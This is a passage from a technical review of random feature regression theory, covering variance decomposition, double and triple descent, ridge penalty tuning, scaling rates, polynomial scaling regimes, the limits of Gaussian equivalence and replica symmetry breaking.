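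Adlam and Pennington avoid the choice by treating all sources alike. With two sources, F and the data, they define

- V_F, the variance over F of the prediction averaged over the data,
- V_D, the variance over the data of the prediction averaged over F,
- V_FD, the total variance minus V_F and V_D.

V_FD is never negative and measures the interaction. For any number of sources, exactly one split of this kind does not depend on their order and is consistent when one averages over some of them. Statisticians call it the analysis of variance.

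The split into label noise, training inputs and F has seven terms. Two of them vanish, the noise alone and the noise combined with F, because noise has no systematic effect once one averages over the inputs it was attached to. For clean labels, the remaining terms in the running example are:

| p/n | Bias | Inputs alone | F alone | F and inputs together | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.273 | 0.035 | 0.250 | 0.487 | 1.04 |
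| 0.9 | 0.112 | 0.032 | 0.223 | 2.98 | 3.35 |
| 1.1 | 0.093 | 0.030 | 0.187 | 2.86 | 3.17 |
| 2 | 0.093 | 0.030 | 0.091 | 0.213 | 0.427 |
| 5 | 0.093 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.042 | 0.198 |
| ∞ | 0.093 | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0.122 |

Without label noise, only the interaction term diverges at p = n. Label noise adds two more terms. The one combining noise and inputs stays finite, while the one combining noise, inputs and F equals Δn/(p − n) for p > n and also diverges. Noise therefore makes the peak higher, but the peak occurs even without it.

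In the decomposition by d'Ascoli and colleagues, the feature variance is the sum of the fourth and fifth columns, and the noise variance is the sum of the two noise terms. Their numbers are correct, but the names could make readers think there is a single cause where there is an interaction.

The general formula for the effect of F alone is

V_F = (d/p) · M(1 − M)(u − M²)/(1 − (d/p)M²),

where u is the budget of the third step, equal to min(n, p)/d without a penalty. Adlam and Pennington write their results in terms of the average diagonal entry τ₁ of the inverse kernel matrix and a second trace τ₂. Their proof that only the interactions diverge gives the ratios τ₁′/τ₁² and τ₂′/τ₁² with the wrong sign. The derivative of τ₁ with respect to the penalty must be negative, since a larger penalty makes the inverse smaller.

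The split also predicts how best to divide a fixed number of trained students between new feature matrices and new datasets. Averaging over k_F feature matrices and k_D datasets divides V_F by k_F, the terms without F by k_D, and the interactions of F with the data by k_F·k_D. For a fixed number of students k_F·k_D, the best ratio k_D/k_F is the sum of the terms without F divided by V_F. In the running example with clean labels, this ratio is 0.32 at p = 2n and 1.8 at p = 10n, so narrow students benefit more from new features and wide ones from new data. Simulations with tanh features, d = 8,192 and n = 16,384 confirmed that either kind of averaging lowers the peak. Adlam and Pennington use the term "bagging" for averaging over datasets, but they assume independent datasets of full size. Ordinary bagging resamples a single dataset, so the formula does not directly apply to it.

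*Fluctuations, Bias, Variance & Ensemble of Learners* (Loureiro, Gerbelot, Refinetti and colleagues, 2022) rigorously extends the analysis of ensembles to general convex losses, including those used for classification.

### Two peaks as the sample size grows

So far n has been fixed. When n grows at fixed width, noisy labels can produce two peaks, which *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* calls the nonlinear peak (at n = p) and the linear peak (near n = d). Under the ridgeless formulas, a student with p = 10d features and very noisy labels, Δ = 5, has these errors:

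| n/d | erf features | sign features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.7 | 6.8 |
| 1.1 | 11.8 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| 10 | diverges | diverges |
| 20 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

Always predicting zero gives an error of 6. The error has two peaks with the nearly linear erf features and one with the strongly nonlinear sign features. The name "triple descent" is slightly inaccurate, because the error usually rises from the start, with no descent before the first peak.

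The peak near n = d comes from the term that combines noise and inputs, Δ(d/n)h²/(1 − (d/n)h²). At n = d, the factor multiplying Δ grows like 1/(2√b) as the nonlinearity ratio b goes to zero, so it diverges for a linear activation. For sign features, the factor never exceeds 0.33. With clean labels, (1 − h)² replaces Δ and the peak disappears.

This term does not depend on F, so averaging over F cannot reduce it, though averaging over independent datasets would. *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* reports that averaging ten students with different features flattens the peak at n = p but leaves the one near n = d almost unchanged. The paper attributes this to self-induced regularisation, which has already damped the linear peak. The symmetric split gives a more direct reason, which is that the term is independent of F.

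The eigenvalues of XᵀX/n explain the two peaks. For n between d and p, they form a group of d large values from the linear part of the features and a group of small ones from the nonlinear part. The smallest nonzero eigenvalue reaches zero only at n = p, where the weight vector ŵ becomes very long. Near n = d, the nonlinear part keeps all nonzero eigenvalues away from zero, so the length of ŵ stays moderate. But the smallest eigenvalue of the linear group has its minimum there, so the student's linear rule v = Fŵ/√p becomes long. The overlap q_w therefore peaks at n = p, and q_s peaks near n = d.

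Both peaks also occurred in three-layer tanh networks with 196 inputs, trained on noisy labels from an untrained ReLU network. The linear peak appeared early in training and the nonlinear peak much later. This is because gradient descent fits each direction in a time inversely proportional to its eigenvalue, and only the nonlinear peak comes from vanishing eigenvalues.

On MNIST images, the error curve of the random feature model changed little. Networks trained on CIFAR10 overfit over a broad region at n below d instead of showing a distinct linear peak. Real images have directions of very different variance, and each group of directions can produce its own linear peak. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (2026) studies data from several groups and uses random features with a linear activation, so any additional structure in the error curve comes from the data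 rather than a nonlinearity.

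## Choosing the width and the ridge penalty

The peak at p = n appears only in students trained with little or no penalty, and a well-chosen penalty removes it. The best penalty depends on the noise, the activation function and the width, and it is easiest to find for a very wide student.

### Self-induced regularisation

In the kernel limit, the nonlinear part of the features adds κ*² to the diagonal of the kernel matrix, in the same place as λ. Leaving out κ0, the student inverts

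κ1² CCᵀ/d + (κ*² + λ)I,

where the rows of C are the training inputs. Ordinary ridge regression on the d inputs inverts the same matrix, with κ*² + λ as its penalty. The student therefore learns a regularised linear rule even at λ = 0, which Mei and Montanari call self-induced regularisation.

The remaining κ1² on the diagonal belongs to the linear kernel. That kernel's many small off-diagonal entries together matter as much as its diagonal, so the κ1² term does not act as a penalty.

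### The best penalty for a very wide student

Let a = b + λ/κ1² be the total penalty relative to the linear part of the kernel, and let t run over the eigenvalues of CᵀC/d. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue t, ridge regression misses a fraction a/(t + a) of the teacher's coefficient, and the label noise adds a variance of Δt/(t + a)². The test error is therefore

E = Δ + ⟨(a² + Δt)/(t + a)²⟩,

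averaged over the eigenvalues, and its derivative is

dE/da = 2(a − Δ)⟨t/(t + a)³⟩.

The average on the right is positive, so the error falls until a = Δ and then rises. *Uncertainty Quantification of Next Generation Reservoir Computing* (2026) contains the same argument for linear regression. Its loss is an average over samples instead of a sum, so its best penalty is Δd/n.

For a teacher of unit norm, the best total penalty is thus κ*² + λ = κ1²Δ, which means

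λ = κ1²(Δ − b).

When Δ is at most b, this is zero or negative, and the best nonnegative penalty for a wide student is λ = 0. The condition Δ ≤ b means that the signal-to-noise ratio 1/Δ is at least 1/b, which is about 1.75 for sign features, 2.75 for ReLU and 10.6 for erf.

A Bayesian argument explains the result. If the teacher's coefficients are independent standard Gaussians, ridge regression with a = Δ computes their posterior mean, and no other method has a lower expected squared error. The nonlinear part of the kernel acts as assumed label noise of variance b, so λ has to supply only the rest. If the real noise variance is below b, the assumed noise is too high even at λ = 0, and a negative λ would be better, as Simon and colleagues note for their own condition on zero penalty.

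Once b is below Δ, the choice of activation function no longer matters for a wide student, since the right λ brings every such function to the same total penalty. With n/d = 2 and Δ = 1:

| Activation | E at λ = 0 | Best λ | E at the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign | 1.441 | 0.273 | 1.414 |
| ReLU | 1.498 | 0.159 | 1.414 |
| erf | 1.744 | 0.384 | 1.414 |

Mei and Montanari reach the same threshold by a longer route. They define the critical ratio as

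(ω² − ω)/((1 − n/d)ω + n/d),

where ω is the negative root of a quadratic equation. It looks as if this depends on n/d. But the quadratic equation states that ω² − ω equals 1/b times the denominator, so the ratio is 1/b for every n/d. Their expression for the best penalty likewise reduces to κ1²(Δ − b)d/n, which is the value above in their units.

This rule holds only if Δ includes any nonlinear part of the target, which the student cannot learn in the proportional limit. For example, if the linear part has variance 1 and the nonlinear part 0.5, a ReLU student needs a small positive λ even with noiseless labels, while a sign student needs none. The derivation also requires inputs with the same variance in every direction and a teacher with no preferred direction. Otherwise the best penalty differs between directions, and a single λ is a compromise.

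### Narrower students

Mei and Montanari evaluated their formula for ReLU features with n/d = 10 and signal-to-noise ratios of 5 and 1/5 (Δ = 0.2 and Δ = 5). On every curve with a fixed λ, the test error was lowest in the limit p/d → ∞. The peak at p = n shrank as λ grew. When λ was set to its best value for each width, the peak vanished and the error fell steadily as p increased.

The results in the wide limit for these two settings agree with the critical ratio of 2.75. At Δ = 0.2 the best λ is zero, and the error is 0.222, compared with 0.2217 at the ideal total penalty, so the excess self-induced regularisation barely raises the error. At Δ = 5 the best λ is 1.16, which lowers the error from 5.51 to 5.35.

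Mei and Montanari prove the result on λ in the wide limit and the fall of the ridgeless error beyond p = n, but they infer the other statements about width from their plots. The statement about fixed λ does not hold in general. For example, with ReLU features, Δ = 5 and two samples per dimension, a very wide student with a tiny λ has an error of about 7.2, while a student with no features has an error of 6.

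The statement about tuned λ is more robust. For sign features with n/d = 2 and clean labels, minimising the fraction for E over λ gives:

| p/n | E without penalty | Best λ | E at the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.044 | 1.05 | 0.707 |
| 1 | diverges | 0.43 | 0.530 |
| 2 | 0.427 | 0.14 | 0.355 |
| 5 | 0.198 | 0 | 0.198 |
| ∞ | 0.122 | 0 | 0.122 |

The labels here contain no noise, but students narrower than about 3.5n still need a positive penalty. With few features, the nonlinear part adds noise to the student's output, and a penalty reduces this noise by keeping the weights small. The critical ratio 1/b therefore applies only to wide students. At p = 2n, setting λ = 0 makes the error 20% higher than necessary.

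### Why width helps once the penalty is right

Simon and colleagues prove that with the best penalty, the error never rises when p or n increases, and strictly falls if the kernel can capture any part of the target. Their theorem applies to every kernel and target that their formula covers, so it does not require isotropic inputs or a linear teacher.

One can see the reason by rearranging the formula. Let mode k of the kernel have learnability L_k and contain a part ρ_k of the teacher's variance. Let s₁ be the sum of all L_k and s₂ the sum of their squares. Then

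E = [Σ ρ_k((1 − L_k)² + A·L_k(1 − L_k)) + Δ] / [1 − s₂/n − A(s₁ − s₂)/n],

A = (s₁ − s₂)/(p − s₂).

The width p appears only in A. If we add features to a student with its best penalty and raise λ just enough to keep the constant g in L_k = Λ_k/(Λ_k + g) unchanged, every L_k, s₁ and s₂ stays the same and A becomes smaller. This lowers the numerator and raises the denominator, so the error falls. Retuning λ can only lower it further. The same argument works for additional samples, because n appears only in the denominator.

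The formula relies on a Gaussian assumption. Simon and colleagues tested it with 256 CIFAR10 images and random ReLU features, taking the eigenvalues from the full dataset, and the measured errors closely matched the predictions. Defilippis and colleagues proved that the formula is accurate for finite n and p under a concentration condition. For typical spectra, the formula's relative error is of order 1/√n + 1/√p, up to logarithms.

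The result also requires the features to be independent draws from one distribution, and it does not hold for every architecture. *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) cites a calculation in which convolutional networks, unlike fully connected ones, can reach their lowest error at a finite width.

### When a wide student should fit its training data exactly

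In the isotropic model, the choice between λ = 0 and λ > 0 depends on whether Δ exceeds b. Directions in real data differ widely in importance, and two power laws are commonly used to describe this. The kernel's eigenvalues fall as Λ_k = k^(−α), with α > 1, and the teacher's variance in mode k falls as k^(−β). A larger β means a simpler target, with more of its variance in the first few modes.

For the kernel limit and 1 < β < 2α + 1, Simon and colleagues show that zero penalty is optimal for large n exactly when

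σ_rel² ≤ (β − α)/(α(α − 1)).

Here σ_rel² is the noise variance divided by the error that an unpenalised student would have without noise. For α = 1.5 and β = 2, the noise variance may reach two thirds of that error.

The Bayesian argument also explains this condition. When β = α, the teacher's variance is spread over the modes as the kernel assumes, so the best λ equals the noise and is zero only for clean labels. When β > α, the teacher has less variance in the higher modes than the kernel assumes. These modes then act as a stronger penalty than clean labels require, so no added penalty is needed even when the labels are somewhat noisy. The isotropic model is an extreme case, in which the kernel gives weight b to nonlinear modes but a linear teacher has no variance in them.

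Simon and colleagues also bound the cost of too much regularisation. If R is the ratio of training error to test error and R* its best value, the test error exceeds its minimum by a factor of at least

1 + ((α − 1)/α)²(√R − √R*)²

for large n. With α = 1.5 and R* = 0, stopping at a training error half as large as the test error costs at least 5.6%. They call overfitting "obligatory" in such cases, because fitting the training data less closely makes the predictions measurably worse.

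The experiments used kernel regression with a convolutional neural tangent kernel, which describes a very wide convolutional network whose weights stay close to their starting values. On MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR10, test error was lowest when the ratio of training error to test error was close to zero. Adding artificial label noise raised the best ratio clearly above zero. The measured α and β were close to each other on these datasets, and together with the noise level, they were enough to predict the error curve up to a constant factor.

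However, the error without noise shrinks as n grows, so σ_rel² stays fixed only if the noise variance shrinks in proportion. If the noise variance is constant, σ_rel² eventually exceeds any threshold, and the student needs a positive penalty.

### Error rates and the number of features

For constant noise, the same two power laws determine how fast E approaches Δ. Suppose that the student learns about K modes, those with Λ_k above g. It then misses a signal of order K^(−(β−1)), and estimating K coefficients from n noisy examples adds an error of order ΔK/n. The two are equal when K is about n^(1/β), so the best excess error E − Δ is of order

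n^(−(β−1)/β).

The required penalty is λ ≈ n^(1−α/β), which grows with n if β > α and shrinks if β < α. If β ≤ 2α + 1, no method can guarantee a better rate for all targets of this kind. For simpler targets, with β > 2α + 1, the error rate of ridge regression stays at n^(−2α/(2α+1)), because the penalty also slightly shrinks the first few coefficients.

In the formula for E, A is of order K/p, so a finite width adds a term of order

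(K/p)·K^(−min(α, β−1)).

This term does not slow the rate if p is at least of order n^(1/β) for β ≤ α + 1, or n^(1−α/β) for β between α + 1 and 2α + 1. Defilippis and colleagues derive these minimum widths. For targets with β between α + 1 and 2α + 1, they improve on a 2017 result by Rudi and Rosasco, who had shown that a larger number of features is enough. With α = 2, the rates and widths are:

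| β | Best excess error | Minimum p | Sufficient p (Rudi and Rosasco) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | n^(−1/2) | n^(1/2) | |
| 3 | n^(−2/3) | n^(1/3) | n^(2/3) |
| 4 | n^(−3/4) | n^(1/2) | n^(5/8) |
| 5 | n^(−4/5) | n^(3/5) | n^(3/5) |

With a million examples and β = 4, about 1,000 features match the full kernel's rate, up to a constant factor. As β grows, the minimum width falls and then rises. It rises because simple targets have so little error in the kernel limit that even small random variation between features adds noticeably to it.

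These numbers are far below n, while an unpenalised student needs p well above n. In the running example with sign features, n/d = 2 and clean labels, the error comes within 10% of the kernel limit only at about p = 26n. Atanasov and colleagues find that the extra error of an unpenalised student contains the factor n/(p − n) for linear random features with any input covariance, so the problem is not specific to isotropic data. The relevant comparison is between p and s₁, the sum of the learnabilities. Without a penalty and with p > n, s₁ equals n, but with the best penalty it is only of order n^(1/β).

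The rates also show how much the benefit of width depends on tuning. When β < α + 1 and the noise is constant, a student with about n^(1/β) features reaches the best rate even if the penalty is far too small, because having few features also regularizes the fit. In the same setting, if p ≥ n and λ is below about n^(1−α), the excess error does not fall as n grows, because the student keeps fitting the noise. Defilippis and colleagues show that their error bound holds for the best penalty, but it does not extend to arbitrarily small ones.

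According to *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, a badly tuned random feature model can still be used to label fresh inputs for training a second one. The second model can reach the best rate even if the first model's error does not fall with n, but it cannot improve on the rate of a single well-tuned model.

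## Sample sizes and widths that grow faster than the dimension

In the proportional limit the student learns only the linear part of the teacher, because n and p, as fixed multiples of d, are negligible next to the number of quadratic coefficients. A polynomial in d variables has about

N_ℓ = d^ℓ/ℓ!

coefficients of degree ℓ, so N₁ = d and N₂ = d²/2. Raising the ratios n/d and p/d after taking the limit doesn't help, because the error levels off at Δ plus the variance of the teacher's nonlinear part.

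The proportional limit can mislead at realistic sizes. For a very wide ReLU student trained on 600 examples with no penalty, the mode formula of Simon and colleagues predicts that the student captures about 2% of each quadratic coefficient when d = 200, close to the zero that the limit predicts. When d = 30, the formula predicts about three quarters. A theory of the d = 30 case has to let n and p grow like powers of d.

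### A polynomial teacher and one overlap per degree

Aguirre-López, Franz and Pastore (2024), in *Random features and polynomial rules*, carry out the replica calculation for such powers. Their teacher is a random polynomial,

ν = Σ_ℓ τ_ℓ Σ θ_ρ₁…ρ_ℓ c_ρ₁⋯c_ρ_ℓ/√N_ℓ,

where the inner sum runs over all sets of ℓ different input coordinates. The coefficients θ are independent standard Gaussians. The weights satisfy Σ τ_ℓ² = 1, so τ_ℓ² is the share of the signal's variance that has degree ℓ. The label is ν plus noise for regression and the sign of ν for classification.

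The student is the usual random feature model, with p growing like d^L for some whole number L. The covariance of features i and j is κ1² r_ij + μ₂² r_ij² + μ₃² r_ij³ + …, where r_ij is the correlation between their arguments and the μ_ℓ are the Hermite coefficients of σ (μ₁ = κ1). In the proportional limit, only the diagonal entries matter for powers above the first, but here the off-diagonal entries matter for every power up to L. For ℓ > L, the matrix with entries r_ij^ℓ is still close to the identity, so that part of the features acts as independent noise. For ℓ < L, the matrix has about N_ℓ large eigenvalues, each near p/N_ℓ, and the rest are close to zero. For ℓ = L, the eigenvalues follow a Marchenko–Pastur law with ratio p/N_L.

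The student therefore behaves like a polynomial of degree L plus noise. Its degree-ℓ part has the same form as the teacher's, with μ_ℓ s in place of τ_ℓ θ, where

s_ρ₁…ρ_ℓ = (1/√p) Σ_i w_i F_ρ₁i ⋯ F_ρ_ℓi.

For ℓ = 1 this is the linear rule v = Fw/√p, and for L = 1 the whole construction reduces to the Gaussian equivalence of the first step. Each degree has its own overlap with the teacher, m_ℓ = θ·s/N_ℓ, and its own size, q_ℓ = ‖s‖²/N_ℓ. If the constant part of the features plays no role, the regression error is

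E = Δ + Σ_(ℓ≤L) ‖τ_ℓθ − μ_ℓs‖²/N_ℓ + Σ_(ℓ>L) τ_ℓ² + μ_(>L)² q_w,

with μ_(>L)² the sum of all μ_k² above degree L. The four terms are the noise in the new label, the mismatch in the degrees within reach, the part of the teacher beyond degree L, and the noise from the student's own higher-degree features.

The student can learn the degree-ℓ part of the teacher only if μ_ℓ is not zero. The ReLU has μ₃ = 0, and in simulations with a purely cubic teacher, a ReLU student's classification error stayed at 1/2 however many examples it had. The ELU, which equals u for positive u and e^u − 1 for negative u, has μ₃ ≠ 0, and a student using it did learn the rule.

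### Learning by degrees

Most of the replica calculation carries over, including the copies of the student, the Gaussian outputs, the overlaps and the symmetric ansatz. The new difficulty is the integral over the weights, which contains the determinant of a sum of matrices, one for each degree. Aguirre-López and colleagues split the determinant by arguing that the matrices act on nearly orthogonal directions. For different sets of coordinates, the products F_ρ₁i⋯F_ρ_ℓi, regarded as vectors with p entries, have small scalar products when p is large. The logarithm of the determinant then becomes a sum over degrees, and each degree contributes its own Marchenko–Pastur law. This splitting is an approximation at finite d.

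For the squared loss, the result is one set of ridge equations per degree:

V̂_ℓ = (n/N_ℓ) μ_ℓ²/(1 + V), m̂_ℓ = (n/N_ℓ) μ_ℓτ_ℓ/(1 + V), m_ℓ = V_ℓ m̂_ℓ.

The degrees affect one another through the noise from the higher-degree features and through V = Σ μ_ℓ²V_ℓ + μ_(>L)²V_w, which they all share. If n grows like d^K with K below L, then n/N_ℓ goes to infinity for degrees below K, and the student learns them completely. For degrees above K this ratio goes to zero, and the student learns nothing about them. The student partly learns degree K, so the error falls in steps as n passes d, d²/2, d³/6 and so on.

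The simulations show these steps at d = 30. With 10,000 ELU features, λ = 10⁻⁸ and a teacher with equal linear and quadratic parts, the classification error dropped once when n was of order d and again when n was of order d². It then rose to a peak near n = p. The theory with L = 3, chosen using the rule L ≈ log p/log d (2.7 here), followed the averages of 50 runs over several orders of magnitude in n. When p varied at n = 10,000, the theories with L = 1, 2 and 3 each fitted the measurements in a different range of p, and the measured points moved smoothly from one curve to the next.

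The peak at n = p comes from the noise term. A plain polynomial student, without the higher-degree features, would not have one. In the limit, the degrees below L stay fully learned throughout the peak. In the simulations, however, the linear and quadratic overlaps, which had already settled, became noisy again near n = p, probably because the weight vector ŵ becomes very long there and each coefficient s is a random-looking combination of its entries. The noise in s vanishes as d grows but is still visible at d = 30. The predicted peak height was also only qualitatively right for a purely linear teacher. Aguirre-López and colleagues leave the finite-size correction to later work.

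### Which of n and p sets the degree

Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime*, prove the corresponding result for ridge regression without replicas. They let n grow like d^K and p like d^L, where K and L are now any positive numbers. The student fits the best polynomial approximation to the target whose degree is the smaller of K and L, rounded down. Away from the peak at n = p, they summarise the error as

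E(n, p) ≈ max{E(n, ∞), E(∞, p)}.

The smaller of the sample size and the number of features determines the highest-degree part of the teacher that the student can fit. With d = 100, a student trained on a million examples (on the scale of d³) but with only 10,000 features (on the scale of d²) can't fit the cubic part of the teacher. It would need more features to do so, no matter how much data it had.

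If n and p both grow like d^ℓ for a whole number ℓ, the error has the same form as in the proportional limit. All the ridge formulas of the third step apply after these substitutions:

- N_ℓ replaces d.
- μ_ℓ² replaces κ1², and the sum of the higher μ_k² replaces κ*².
- The teacher's variance above degree ℓ joins the label noise.

For ReLU features, the nonlinearity ratio b is π − 3 ≈ 0.142 at quadratic scaling, compared with 0.363 at linear scaling. For a purely quadratic teacher with n = d² and no penalty, the test error is 0.134 + 2.65Δ at p = 2n and 0.021 + 1.65Δ in the kernel limit. In the proportional formulas, this whole teacher counts as noise, so the predicted error is at least 1 + Δ.

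The same substitution shows how extra data can increase the error. With a linear teacher and a very wide, unpenalised ReLU student, the error is close to Δ when n lies well between d and d², rises to about 1.9Δ near n = d²/2, and then returns to Δ. Around d²/2 there is enough data for the student's quadratic coefficients to fit noise, but not enough to determine that they should be zero. Hu and colleagues note that such a peak can occur at every n = d^ℓ/ℓ!, which generalises the linear peak at n = d. Aguirre-López and colleagues found that 400 examples gave a higher error than 200 at some widths, using a linear teacher, d = 30 and λ = 10⁻⁴. In the same setting, the best student had more features than samples with 40 examples, but fewer with 200 or 400.

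Hu and colleagues find that letting p/n go to infinity within the same power of d is enough to reach the error of kernel regression, and that a higher power gives no further improvement. With a fixed ratio p/n, the student's error can remain higher. This is compatible with the result that far fewer than n features can match the rate at which the kernel's error falls, because the rate results hold the dimension and the kernel fixed and ignore constant factors, whereas Hu and colleagues compute the error itself up to a vanishing difference.

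They also plot the error against the length of the weight vector instead of the number of features, for d = 100 and n = 12,500. The double descent curve then becomes the U-shaped curve found in textbooks, because the length also peaks at n = p.

Their theorem assumes inputs on a sphere, a positive penalty and random coefficients in the high-degree part of the target, though they conjecture that any fixed target gives the same result. The proof uses the log-determinant method of Mei and Montanari, with matrices whose entries are polynomials of the inputs and weights. The proof also shows that a Gaussian model with matching covariances has the same limiting error at every power of d. Hu and colleagues warn that this equivalence is specific to the squared loss with a ridge penalty.

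### When the Gaussian replacement gives the wrong error

Wen and colleagues work out what goes wrong for other losses when n and p both grow like d². The simplest example has features of pure degree two and infinite width, so that the student is a quadratic form

ŷ = (c·Bc − tr B)/√2

with a trainable d × d matrix B. Let the label be He₂(e·c) = ((e·c)² − 1)/√2 for some unit vector e. The teacher then corresponds to the matrix B = eeᵀ, which has a single nonzero eigenvalue. After ridge regression on a number of examples of order d², the trained matrix is a multiple of eeᵀ plus a remainder whose eigenvalues are all small. On a new input the output is therefore

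ŷ ≈ α He₂(a) + δg, with a = e·c,

where g is a standard Gaussian independent of a. The remainder contributes a sum of many small terms, and the central limit theorem makes it Gaussian. The first part comes from one large eigenvalue, so there is nothing to average, and it keeps the skewed shape of a shifted chi-squared variable. In the proportional limit α goes to zero, and the problem disappears.

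The Gaussian replacement still matches the means and covariances. As in the earlier tests on images, this is enough when the training loss and the test error are both squared, but not when the training loss is logistic or hinge, or when the test error counts wrong signs.

The replacement therefore fails only if one of the losses is not the squared loss and the label depends on some fixed direction of the input. This dependence can be nonlinear, as in He₂(e·c), which is a function of e·c. A product of e·c and another polynomial can cause the same failure.

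A random quadratic teacher is safe because its matrix has many small eigenvalues and no dominant one, which makes the signal nearly Gaussian. A signal of fixed degree and unit variance becomes Gaussian exactly when its fourth moment tends to 3, the value for a standard Gaussian.

This criterion flags the classification experiments of Aguirre-López and colleagues, in which the teacher has a linear part and the test error counts wrong signs. Their formula still matched the experiments, which a symmetry may explain. Reversing the signs of the linear and quadratic signals together reverses the label, so the label is uncorrelated with the square of the linear signal. A student trained with the squared loss therefore gains nothing by fitting that square.

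### The corrected model

The repair keeps the dangerous direction exact and replaces everything else. For a label that depends on one projection a = e·c, the conditional Gaussian equivalent model of Wen and colleagues has the features

x_CG = κ0·1 + κ1 r₁ a + μ₂ r₂ He₂(a) + x̃.

The i-th entries of r₁ and r₂ are f_i·e/√d and (f_i·e)²/d. The vector x̃ is Gaussian and independent of a. It contains the linear and quadratic parts of the features in all remaining directions, plus independent noise for degrees three and above. If the label depends on k directions, the model has k(k + 1)/2 such non-Gaussian terms, which stays fixed as d grows. If there are no such directions, the model reduces to the ordinary Gaussian model.

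The model is still solvable. Once the value of a is fixed for each example, the remaining features are Gaussian, and Gordon's comparison inequality reduces training to a problem with on the order of k² scalars. To show that the true features give the same limiting errors, Wen and colleagues swap examples one at a time, as Hu and Lu did. They need two rounds, one for the parts of degree three and higher and one for the remaining lower-degree parts.

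The theorem assumes a polynomial activation whose linear coefficient κ1 shrinks slowly with d. It also assumes smooth losses, which excludes the hinge loss and the count of wrong signs. The experiments go well beyond these assumptions. The main one used ReLU features with d = 50, n = 1,250 and λ = 10⁻³. In it, Wen and colleagues compared two teachers for which the ordinary Gaussian model makes identical predictions. One teacher, 1 + 2He₂(e·c) + He₃(e·c), depends on a single direction, and the other is a random polynomial with the same variance in each degree. They trained with the squared or the hinge loss and tested with the squared error or the error rate. The Gaussian prediction was right in all four combinations for the random polynomial, but only when both losses were squared for the single-direction teacher. The corrected model matched the simulations in every case.

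They show the gap in plots, and the quadratic example above gives an idea of its size. Suppose the teacher's signal accounts for 80% of the variance of the student's output. The Gaussian formula gives a probability of 14.8% that the output and signal have opposite signs, but with the chi-squared shape the probability is 16.8%. If the signal accounts for 96% of the variance, the Gaussian formula gives 6.3% and the true value is 5.7%. The Gaussian formula can therefore be too low or too high, and the error isn't large in this example.

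It also affects the interpolation threshold. For logistic labels that depend on one direction, with d = 50 and n = 1,125, Wen and colleagues measured how many features make the training set separable. The corrected model closely matched the measured boundary, while the ordinary Gaussian model missed it. For random labels, the threshold is p = n/2, which is Cover's result.

*Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* reports a failure of Gaussian universality for non-Gaussian inputs when the loss is not squared. This failure follows the same pattern, and it appeared with only 30 weights and 50 samples.

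### Choosing the formula for a given n, p and d

The learnabilities of all modes sum to at most min(n, p). A student can therefore capture at most a fraction min(n, p)/N₂ of the teacher's quadratic coefficients, where N₂ = d²/2.

1. If the ratio is at most a few percent, use the proportional formulas, with any convex loss. Add the variance of the teacher's nonlinear part to Δ.
2. If the ratio is larger and both the training loss and the test error are squared, use the mode formula of Simon and colleagues with N_ℓ modes of eigenvalue μ_ℓ²/N_ℓ for each degree. No choice of L is necessary, since degrees out of reach automatically get a learnability near zero. The finite-size guarantee of Defilippis and colleagues covers this kind of formula.
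3. If the ratio is larger and one of the losses is not squared, check whether the label depends on a few fixed directions and whether μ₂ is nonzero. If both hold and n and p are on the scale of d², use the corrected model. For a teacher spread over many coefficients, use the Gaussian model with L ≈ log p/log d.
4. If the teacher is unknown, train one student and plot a histogram of its outputs on new inputs. A skewed histogram rules out the Gaussian formula for any loss but the squared one. A Gaussian histogram is necessary for the formula to hold but does not guarantee it.

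Some examples:

| d | n | p | min(n, p)/N₂ | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 0.6% | Proportional |
| 100 | 300 | 600 | 6% | Proportional, with a small error for quadratic teachers |
| 30 | 600 | 10,000 | 133% | Degree by degree |
| 50 | 1,250 | 2,500 | 100% | Degree by degree if both losses are squared, otherwise check the teacher's directions |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 200% | Degree by degree, with p as the limit |

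When d is small and n is close to p, none of the limiting formulas is reliable enough to replace a simulation. When n and p are on the scale of d³ or above, Wen and colleagues expect the same correction to work with more non-Gaussian terms, but their theorem only covers scales up to d².

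## Non-convex losses, unusual data and trained features

The predictions so far hold for a convex loss, inputs built from Gaussian coordinates and a feature matrix that does not depend on the labels. Training a neural network usually violates at least one of these conditions. Measurements can detect each violation.

### When copies of the student differ

The symmetric ansatz gives every pair of copies the same overlap. The random energy model, which has no structure, shows how this can fail. In this model, each of the student's p weights is +1 or −1, and the training objective H assigns each of the 2^p weight vectors an independent Gaussian number with mean zero and variance p. About 2^p·e^(−u²p/2) weight vectors have an objective below −up. This number falls below one once u exceeds √(2 log 2) ≈ 1.18, so the lowest objective is close to −1.18p.

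The symmetric calculation puts all r copies on different weight vectors. Then ⟨Z^r⟩ = ⟨Z⟩^r, and

(1/p) log Z = log 2 + β²/2.

The average objective per weight is −β, minus the slope of the log partition function per weight in β. At β = 2 it is −2, far below the true minimum. The entropy, the logarithm of the number of weight vectors over which the probability is spread, is log 2 − β²/2 per weight. It is negative above β = 1.18, which would mean fewer than one weight vector.

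To repair the calculation, arrange the r copies in groups of m and put all copies of a group on the same weight vector. This gives

(1/(rp)) log⟨Z^r⟩ = (log 2)/m + mβ²/2.

The symmetric ansatz is the case m = 1. For β above 1.18, the stationary point is m = 1.18/β, which breaks replica symmetry, and the average objective stays at the correct value of −1.18 per weight. The overlap between two copies is then zero with probability m and one with probability 1 − m. At β = 2, two students drawn for the same data are identical 41% of the time and otherwise unrelated.

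The same failure occurs in a real learning problem, a perceptron with binary weights and random labels. Following the symmetric solution until the overlap between copies reaches one gives a capacity of 4/π ≈ 1.27 labels per weight. But each of the 2^p weight vectors reproduces n random labels with probability 2^(−n), so n cannot exceed p. The accepted capacity is about 0.83.

### Two tests of the ansatz

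The first test checks the entropy. When the weights are discrete, a negative entropy rules out the symmetric solution.

The second test looks at the curvature of the replica function Φ at the symmetric saddle point, in directions that change the overlaps of some pairs of copies but not others. For a student with feature covariance eigenvalues e_i, the saddle point is stable if

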